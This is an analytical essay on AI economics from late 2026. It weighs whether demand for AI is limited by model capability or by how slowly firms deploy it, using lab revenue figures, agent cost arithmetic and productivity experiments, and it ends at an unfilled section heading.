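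Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is a more serious challenge. The 2025 essay held that its argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In a footnote to the later guide, the two authors concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, though he also says that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

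The concession matters more now that METR's staff think AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. Still, faster research doesn't guarantee faster adoption. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a note in which the trading firm Citadel Securities makes this point and argues that commentators confuse technology that can improve itself with adoption that speeds itself up. That is a good reply as long as firms have to reorganise around each new system themselves, and nobody has yet shown that new systems can do most of the reorganising for them.

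The two authors haven't changed their main conclusion. In November 2026 they helped found a research organisation on obstacles to AI's effects. Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), says that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

### OpenAI's capability overhang

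OpenAI has made a similar argument about its own customers. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. To estimate this gap, OpenAI compared people on the same $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus subscription. It counted the tokens that the models generated while reasoning about each person's requests, and called the total "thinking capabilities".

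Users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of this reasoning as the median user. They used almost three times as much per message, so they seem both to send more messages and to ask harder questions. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much as the median subscriber. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19 per cent had never tried data analysis and 14 per cent had never tried a reasoning model.

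These figures show that people use ChatGPT unequally, but not that most of them use it too little. A programmer may have seven times as much difficult work for it as someone who wants recipes and help with letters. OpenAI admits that the comparison is an imperfect proxy, because it doesn't measure the upper limit of what the tools can do. A better test would be to compare people in the same job, or to teach light users new uses and see whether they continue with them and get more done.

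The technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that the problem is the product. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who use it a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. Talk of a "capability gap" looks to him like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that clearly meets a widespread need. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, he is describing a failure of innovation, which OpenAI would have to fix itself.

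Closing the overhang wouldn't necessarily increase OpenAI's profits either. Heavy and typical Plus subscribers pay the same fee, and OpenAI notes that seven times as much thinking takes seven times as much computing. If a typical subscriber cost $2 a month to serve, a heavy one would cost $14, leaving OpenAI $6 of the $20 fee instead of $18. OpenAI gains from heavier use only if that use leads people to keep subscribing, move to a more expensive plan or pay by the token.

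OpenAI may be right that its typical subscriber underuses ChatGPT, but it still needs better models if it wants to charge much more. The Decoder reports that the company was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month, and that it would need major improvements in its agents to justify higher prices.

### Amodei's middle position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that both capability and deployment limit demand. In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described fast exponential growth both in what models can do and in their spread through the economy, which lags behind. In response to Patel's comparison with hiring, Amodei said that the delay is real and isn't due only to the models' limitations. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

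His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer working alone can set it up easily and start at once. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and senior managers have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million. They then have to explain the decision to the managers below them and plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. Start-ups adopt such a product many months earlier than a large food company does. Both have access to the same model, so its capability can't fully explain the difference, although the larger company may also have older software that is harder for an agent to work on.

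Other parts of the interview favour the capability view. Large companies took up Claude Code much faster than they took up the ordinary API, which gives a customer's programs direct access to a model. Amodei said this was because Claude Code is a more compelling product. He also said that models weren't yet reliable enough at operating a computer, which was holding back deployment. So he believes that better AI spreads faster, but that no AI would spread instantly.

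As the head of a lab, Amodei has an interest in predicting fast growth, but his caution about buying computing is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. He had a hunch that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" were a year or two away, but he was unsure whether trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one, two or perhaps even five years later. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a lab has to order capacity before it knows when the revenue will arrive. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of computing a year for 2027 and earned $800 billion. By the time it listed in November 2026, the company had still committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure, so a long delay would now be very expensive.

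Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about speed. He told Patel that even very powerful AI might multiply revenue by three to five a year, or perhaps ten. Anthropic's growth of 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 is within that range, since it would multiply revenue by 4.7 if it continued for a year. But Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $68 billion is about 0.14 per cent of the $50 trillion that Patel gives as a minimum for the world's yearly wages. In September, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* A technology can grow fast from such a small base and still take decades to change most work. But if Anthropic kept up its third-quarter growth, its revenue would reach a tenth of those wages in less than three years, and a forecast of change over decades would be hard to defend.

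### What slow deployment would mean for valuations

If deployment is the main limit, labs could increase their revenue for years without releasing a better model. The firm in the earlier example could quadruple the work AI does for it by using its present model for 40 per cent of suitable work instead of 10. If its spending rose in proportion, it would grow by 59 per cent a year if the change took three years, but by only 15 per cent a year if it took ten. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar of profit is worth 75 cents today if it arrives in three years and 39 cents if it arrives in ten. Shareholders could therefore be right about how much AI the world will eventually buy and still have paid too much for their shares, because adoption took longer than they expected.

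Labs may also keep little of the value that deployment creates. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the price of a task to fall drastically once machines can do it. If AI does for $10 what used to cost $100 in wages, most of the saving goes to the employer, who may have to pass it on to customers because of competition. In some fields, labs could get paid even if nobody else gains much. The 2025 guide gives the example of legal services, where rivals use higher productivity to compete harder against each other. Two opposing law firms might both spend heavily on AI and leave their clients no better off.

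Part of the money would go to integrators, the consultants and software companies that help organisations fit AI into their work. In *The Trillion-Dollar AI Question Is Not Adoption. It Is Absorption*, the consultant Jason Zimmerman distinguishes buying and using AI from "absorption", in which a firm redesigns its work around AI, and from the measurable gains that follow. He thinks investors can see the spending but can't yet measure the gains that would justify the labs' valuations. Zimmerman sells help with this kind of change, so he has a reason to stress its difficulty. If he is right, a company might spend several dollars on advice and retraining for every dollar it pays a lab.

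Labs can do some of this work themselves. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they have worked on personalised advice for farmers about applying pesticides. This work brings in revenue and may win loyal customers, but it is likely to be less profitable than selling access to a model, because an engineer can serve far fewer customers at once than a model can.

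Slow deployment also gives competitors time to catch up. A firm that needs three years to reorganise can then buy from any lab that has matched today's best model, possibly at a much lower price. The lab that made today's best model is more likely to keep the customer if the firm has already trained its staff on that lab's tools and connected those tools to its records, because switching would mean repeating some of that work.

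## Who pays AI companies now, for what, and at what price

If high-priced uses are going to bring in most of AI's future revenue, they should already account for a large share of the labs' revenue. They probably do at Anthropic, although the published figures for coding are rough. OpenAI earns about as much from consumers as from businesses, so mass demand already accounts for about half of its revenue.

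### Anthropic's large customers

Anthropic earned 3.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives most of the quarterly figures from the prospectus. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 comes from subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
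| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Growth fell steeply from the previous quarter to 47 per cent, almost the same as at the end of 2025. It had been unusually high in the first half of 2026.

Most of the revenue comes from a small number of organisations. In the twelve months to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, averaging $2.2 million, and supplied 74 per cent of revenue. The rest came from some 40 million smaller customers, who spent about $230 each. More than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier, according to *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026).

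Businesses that pay by use supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic now earns in a quarter. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue this year, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, and it would lose some of that revenue by enforcing them.

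In September, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. In June, PitchBook had estimated 140 per cent, with an upper bound of 170. The increase doesn't show whether capability or deployment had been limiting their spending, because during the same year the customers gained experience and Anthropic released several better models.

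Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none reached 10 per cent. In 2025, two customers supplied 12 per cent each. Anthropic didn't name either 2025 customer, but some investors guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to 量子位's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026). Both tools also offer models from Anthropic's rivals, so they could move their spending easily.

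If the guess is right, some of Anthropic's largest customers combine the spending of many small users. A programmer may pay Cursor a modest monthly subscription, part of which Cursor passes on to Anthropic. Office licences can add up in the same way. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. At the list price of $20 a month, that many licences would cost $113 million a year, enough to make Deloitte one of the 250 or so customers that spend over $10 million, even if most of its staff used Claude only to edit emails. The large customers are therefore good evidence that businesses pay for AI, but weaker evidence that they pay for a few very valuable uses.

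### How much of the revenue comes from coding

According to Morningstar, Claude Code passed $2.5 billion of run-rate revenue in February 2026, about 18 per cent of Anthropic's total of roughly $14 billion at the time. This is the best-supported figure for coding, but it is now ten months old.

Later estimates differ widely. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* cites spring reports that put Claude Code at 50 to 60 per cent of the total. *Private Company Research Note*, an unofficial collection of estimates, puts it at 8 per cent, but seems to have divided February's figure for Claude Code by April's much larger total. Neither is a strong source. Some of the gap may also come from estimates that count all coding with Claude, including through other products such as Cursor, rather than Claude Code alone.

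At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 18 per cent would be $12 billion a year and 60 per cent would be $41 billion. The lower figure leaves out what programmers spend through other companies' tools, so the true amount is probably well above it. AllMind cites a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers that gives some support for this. The survey put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40 per cent overall and 54 per cent for coding. Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that ran the survey, owns Anthropic shares.

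OpenAI hasn't published a figure for coding either. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said coding and cybersecurity products are driving its business sales, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI has moved resources into its coding agent, Codex, and dropped other projects, including a video app.

### What a coding agent costs

*Private Company Research Note* estimates that businesses pay about $13 per developer for each day of Claude Code use, or $150 to $250 per developer per month. AI Tool Briefing gives $500 to $2,000 a month for engineers at large customers. Both ranges are plausible because the bill depends on how much work a developer hands over.

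An agent's bill can rise faster than the length of its jobs. At every step, the agent sends the model the whole record of the job so far. Suppose it starts with 20,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of which the model wrote. After *n* steps, the agent has sent

*20,000n + 1,000n(n − 1)*

tokens of input. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. Caching, which stores text that the model has already read, cuts the price of repeated input by 90 per cent.

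| Steps in the job | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 million | $14.30 | $2.30 |
| 100 | 11.9 million | $48.60 | $6.54 |

Doubling the length of the job almost triples its cost, even with caching. A developer who gives the agent two of the longer jobs each day spends about $13 a day, which matches the lower estimate. One who runs several agents to complete ten such jobs a day spends about $1,300 in a month of 20 working days. If that developer switches to Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model that costs two and a half times as much per token, the monthly bill passes $3,200. An employer's bill can rise this much without any new hires, so a budget that multiplies headcount by a fixed fee will be badly wrong.

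By mid-2026, buyers were complaining about the cost of AI. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), a consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. This second-hand story deserves some suspicion, because that would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly sales at the time. Matt Rogers, who runs the recycling company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* adds that the total cost of AI is changing faster than companies can explain what they get for it.

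A high bill can be worth paying. If a developer costs an employer $10,000 a month, an agent that costs $200 pays for itself by saving about three hours of work a month. At $2,000, it has to save nearly a day a week. An employer can take the smaller saving on trust, but will want evidence of the larger one. Some of the overspending was probably a deployment problem, since a company can set limits and send easy jobs to cheaper models. That would lower the lab's revenue, at least until the company found more work for the agents.

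The complaints didn't stop businesses from spending more. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter after the Axios report.

### Subscriptions, advertising and office licences

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying users by October 2026, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). OpenAI added about 22 million paying users in the third quarter. Advertising in ChatGPT reached a run rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, less than 200 days after it began.

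OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, half from consumers and half from businesses. Consumer revenue had grown by 20 per cent in three months and business revenue had doubled, so businesses supplied about three quarters of the increase. Consumer revenue grew more slowly than the number of subscribers, perhaps because many new subscribers joined partway through the quarter or chose a cheaper plan.

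Revenue per person gives a rough comparison of the two kinds of demand. OpenAI's figures are its third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year, and Anthropic's are for the twelve months to September.

| Who pays | Number | Average per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT subscribers | 100 million | $190 | $19 billion |
| Advertisers, for ChatGPT's free users | 1.1 billion users | $0.91 per user | $1 billion |
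| Anthropic's smaller customers | 40 million | $230 | $9 billion |
| Anthropic's customers above $100,000 | 11,900 | $2.2 million | $26 billion |

The first three rows total $29 billion, slightly more than the last row. Anthropic's large customers now spend at a much higher annual rate than their twelve-month total, perhaps $50 billion a year if they still supply 74 per cent of revenue. Even so, consumers and small buyers already pay the two labs tens of billions of dollars. ChatGPT subscribers alone pay more than the lower estimate of what Anthropic earns from coding, and about half the higher estimate.

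Mass demand also has room to grow. More than 90% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and advertisers pay less than a dollar a year for each of them. Companies could also buy office licences for many more employees. A hypothetical example shows what would happen if paid subscriptions, advertising and office licences all grew, and how the result would compare with coding.

| | Number | Price per year | Total per year |
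|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 180 million people | $190 | $34 billion |
| Advertising | 1 billion free users | $20 | $20 billion |
| Office licences | 200 million employees | $240 | $48 billion |
| Coding agents, light use | 20 million programmers | $2,400 | $48 billion |
| Coding agents, heavy use | 20 million programmers | $12,000 | $240 billion |

The three kinds of mass demand add up to about $100 billion from a billion ordinary users. Twenty million programmers would bring in half that if their employers paid $200 a month each for light use of agents, and more than twice that at $1,000 a month for heavy use. Which market is larger therefore depends mostly on how much employers will pay for each programmer.

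Labs can't count on keeping the mass market to themselves. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, and Google can add Gemini to its search engine, browser and phones at little extra cost to the user. The research firm Emarketer expects 36.6 per cent of American internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent to use Gemini and 5.4 per cent to use Claude, according to MediaPost. So the mass-demand case supports OpenAI's and Google's prospects more than Anthropic's.

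The two kinds of demand are also getting harder to tell apart. Anthropic's standard contract for large organisations charges $20 a month for each employee and bills all use of the models by the token. If an employee starts by asking for help with emails and later hands whole reports to an agent, the employer's annual bill for that person can rise from $240 to $2,400 under the same contract.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

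A lab that releases a better model may gain revenue in two ways. The model may raise absolute capability, which is what the best available models can do, and so make some jobs worth paying for that weren't before. It may also raise the lab's relative capability, which is how its models compare with its rivals' and helps determine which lab gets the money. A lab's sales figures don't separate these two effects.

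OpenAI's revenue grew 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about $6.7 billion, so it must have been about $5.7 billion in the first.

| | Increase in the second quarter | Increase in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $6.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Both | $7.8 billion | $8.7 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together added more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, but Anthropic's share of the increase fell from 87 to 62 per cent. The comparison is rough because, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) points out, Anthropic reports its sales through cloud companies gross, while OpenAI reports some of its own net. It still suggests that spending on AI kept rising and that a larger share of the new spending went to OpenAI.

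The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, large price cuts and more attention to agents. Mowshowitz also pointed to model quality, saying Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Astra was released on 4 September, so it could have affected less than a month of the quarter. If model quality explains the shift, earlier models such as GPT-5.6 must account for much of it.

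Damodaran mentions two other causes, a shortage of computing capacity at Anthropic and a move by some businesses to cheaper open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the quarter, at prices well above those in its long contracts. It probably paid those prices because it needed the capacity urgently, although it may have wanted some of it for research. If a shortage of capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could have raised its prices. Instead, price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without the cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47, so they explain only a little of the fall in growth from 144 per cent.

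Spending growth seems to have slowed most among the largest customers. The top five supplied about 25 per cent of revenue over nine months but only 21 per cent in the third quarter, so they must have supplied about 29 per cent in the first half. If these were the same five companies throughout, and their share was equal in the first two quarters, their spending rose by less than 10 per cent in the third quarter, while everyone else's rose by more than 60 per cent.

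If coding tools like Cursor are among the five, cheap open-weight models are a natural explanation. Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. When Cursor gives a job to Composer, it doesn't have to pay Anthropic for it. The evidence is indirect, but it fits this explanation better than the idea that businesses in general had run out of uses for Claude.

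Customers sometimes choose a lab for reasons unrelated to its models. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Friar said that an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft's cloud had held OpenAI back, and that Anthropic's success had shown her the value of selling through several cloud companies. Some of Anthropic's earlier lead among businesses may therefore have come from its models being easier to buy.

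### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The November figure was some 20 per cent below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion, or growth of about 25 per cent in two months.

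The Journal's sources put at least part of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. One early tester "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how well OpenAI's system operates a computer. This explanation is about the model's capability relative to its rivals, since the tester wasn't complaining that AI had become less useful to him.

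A disappointing release can't easily explain a whole autumn without growth, because OpenAI's revenue would have had to stop rising before many customers could have been disappointed. The strong competition Forlini also mentions, from Google's new Neon model and Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, came too late to affect these figures much, since Neon came out in late November and Ergo in December.

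Falling prices may have contributed to the flat run rate. On 30 September, just as the flat period began, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a test of difficult programming tasks, at about a fifth of the cost per task. If businesses switched to Sol for jobs that made up 30 per cent of their spending on OpenAI's models, and each job cost a fifth as much, their bills would fall by 24 per cent. They would then have to increase their use by almost a third for OpenAI's revenue to stay level. The amount of work that people give to AI could therefore have risen a lot while the run rate stayed flat, but nobody has published the usage figures that would confirm this.

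Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders largely blame the release, and that customers haven't increased their spending. Flat spending despite a new model is hard to explain under either view of demand. Spending should keep rising between releases if customers are still learning to use the models they have, and a new model should have raised it if they are waiting for better ones. Two months is too short to refute either view, and a price cut could hide growth in usage. But the episode counts against a simple version of the capability-bound view, in which every new model brings in more money for its developer.

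Anthropic seems to have kept growing during part of this period. Sacra estimates that its run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. According to a Reuters column that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic calculates the portion from customers who pay by use by multiplying the last 28 days of sales by 13, so a busy month can inflate the figure. If the estimate is about right, OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn wasn't part of a general halt in spending on AI. Many companies use both labs' models and move work between them as new releases change which model does a job best.

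### Open-weight models and falling prices

Open-weight models show most clearly how absolute and relative capability can diverge. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in December 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag varies by field. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

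Users of these models still have to pay for computing, but several companies can compete to run the same model. Businesses that don't want to send data to China can rent Kimi K3 from American firms such as Fireworks, which run it on computers in the United States and keep none of the customer's data.

Suppose a lab's best model does a job that is worth $100 to a customer. An open-weight model does it slightly worse, producing a result worth $90, and costs $5 to run. The customer gains $85 by using the open-weight model, so the lab can charge at most $15. A year later both models have improved, and the results are worth $200 and $190. AI is now twice as useful to the customer, but the lab can still charge at most $15 because its lead over the open-weight model hasn't grown.

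The lab does much better when only its model can do the job, as may happen with the long jobs that require very high reliability. It could then charge up to $200, but only until a rival catches up. If the rival is three months behind, the lab would have to earn most of the profit from each advance in a single quarter, and then make another advance. This is one reason to expect a lab's revenue to depend on continued progress even if its customers would be content with the models they have.

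Actual prices have fallen, though not as far as this example suggests they could. Claude Opus cost $5 per million tokens of input in May 2026 and $4 by November, so customers had to use a quarter more of it for Anthropic to earn the same amount. Anthropic still charges $10 for Fable 5.1. Customers may pay these prices because a three-month gap on a benchmark understates the difference in real work, because they trust Anthropic with their data, or because they would have to test everything again if they changed models. The last reason would matter less if models stopped improving, since a company would have to test a cheaper replacement only once.

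How much a model is used is a poor guide to how much revenue it earns. In one week of August, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that token counts don't translate directly into spending. A model that costs a tenth as much per token must process ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue, so an expensive model can earn most of the revenue even when a cheap one processes most of the tokens.

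## Evidence on how much the buyer's skill and organisation matter

AI labs' sales can't show whether better models or more skilled users add more to demand, since both improved at the same time. Experiments can separate the two effects, either by randomly giving similar people different models or by giving everyone the same model and teaching only some of them how to apply it. Most of these experiments last a few hours and measure the work people produce rather than what their employers spend, so they are only indirect evidence about demand.

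### Programmers with the tools of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in early 2025 in which METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most of them used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

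The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

Some of the evidence suggests that the model was weak. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also said it didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. Inexperience could have been a cause too, since only 44 per cent of them had used Cursor before. But those who had used it lost about as much time as the others, and the researchers found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A few weeks of practice probably wouldn't have solved the problem, although the groups were too small to be sure.

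Being good at the job seems to have reduced the benefit of AI. The programmers lost more time on the tasks they knew best. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) chose a complex task for 96 Google engineers, and those with AI finished about 21 per cent faster. Even a mediocre suggestion can teach an engineer something about a new task, but an engineer who already knows the answer only has to check it.

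METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results cover more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

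Both later results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also put people off.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if participants hold back the tasks where AI would help most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 70 per cent on the other four. The average saving is 34 per cent. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 10 per cent.

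The trial also can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of changes in the users. By late 2025, many programmers had moved from Cursor to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They also had months more practice and were choosing different tasks. Better tools seem more likely to be the main cause, since practice had made no clear difference in the earlier trial. But working with an agent also involves new habits. Some programmers did other things while the agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

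A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), separates the two more clearly. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

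Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in users' skill explain this result. The result is good evidence that people can get more from a better model without any new training or reorganisation. However, the task suits AI unusually well, because a computer can measure exactly how fast a program runs, and improving the program doesn't require knowing a company's history.

Workers' own estimates are much less reliable. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the gain is that large. The programmers in its earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

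### When people make a good answer worse

Better models don't always lead to better work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) is a study of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers doing tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. They earned $15 per task, or twice that if an expert rated the result at least 5 out of 7.

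In Merali's study, access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8 per cent. At that rate, about seven years of progress would match the gain from having a model at all. The 8 per cent figure may be too high, because Merali counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the apparent progress may be the jump from no AI to any AI. However, his participants used a text chatbot with few tools, so the study leaves out much of what agents can do.

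Merali also had experts grade answers that the models wrote by themselves. For this, he used only tasks of analysis and writing.

| Who did the task | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Someone who submitted one of the best answers unchanged would often have earned double, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. People probably couldn't tell that these answers were better than their own.

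This supports the deployment-bound view, because a better model didn't raise quality as long as people worked in the same way. Yet the participants would have scored higher by doing less, without becoming more skilled at using AI. An employer can get the same benefit by letting the model finish some tasks alone, but only if the model is reliable enough that nobody has to check every answer.

People sometimes learn to use a new model very quickly. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people in December 2023 to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each person either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth won a bonus.

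People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people with DALL-E 2. Running the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced 51 per cent of the improvement. The other 49 per cent came from people writing different descriptions once they saw what the new model could do. When GPT-4 automatically rewrote their descriptions, which was meant to save them effort, 58 per cent of the improvement disappeared.

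The researchers describe the quality of the result, from 0 to 1, as

*Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)*

where *θ* is the model's capability, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort the user puts in. Capability and skill multiply each other, like capability and deployment in the earlier example of a firm, but here users can also change how much effort they make. Suppose skill is 1 and each unit of effort costs the user 0.1. With a model of capability 0.5, the best choice is 3.2 units of effort, which gives a quality of 0.80. A model of capability 0.9 would raise quality to 0.94 with the same effort, but the user does better by cutting effort to 2.4 units and accepting 0.89.

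Jahani and colleagues conclude from the formula that a better model encourages people to put in more effort. This holds only when effort is burdensome compared with what it achieves. When the burden is small, as in this example, people use part of the improvement to save themselves work. An employer may then see little change in quality and not notice that staff have more free time.

About half of the improvement depended on the users, but they needed only 25 minutes to adapt. A delay that short wouldn't hold back demand. But they learned so fast because they could immediately compare each attempt with the target, whereas a company that changes how it handles insurance claims may wait months to find out whether the change worked.

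### Teaching people where to use AI

Skill seems to matter little when someone else has defined the problem. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. AI narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education, and heavy users did well regardless of how much effort they made. In a later exercise without AI, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the original problem.

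Running a business with AI advice is harder than using AI on a set task, because owners have to decide what to ask about. In a field experiment in Kenya, advice from GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the average revenue or profit of small businesses. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained more from it than those whose businesses had been doing badly. A model that can reduce differences between people on a set task can therefore increase them when people choose the task themselves.

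The strongest evidence that this kind of knowledge can be taught comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), an experiment on 515 fast-growing start-ups by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, which the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard has summarised. According to the blogger McAulay, all the start-ups had the same AI tools, credits to pay for them and technical training during a three-month programme. Half also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

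The start-ups that received this extra information found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. Both groups had the same tools, so better models can't explain the difference.

The effect on revenue is hard to apply to other companies. Start-ups often earn very little, so a few successful ones can double a group's average. They also have no decades-old software, and a founder can quickly change how everyone works. The increase in uses is more relevant to demand for AI, because it shows that even keen buyers with free credits had missed many uses for the models they had.

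### Why wide adoption has had small effects

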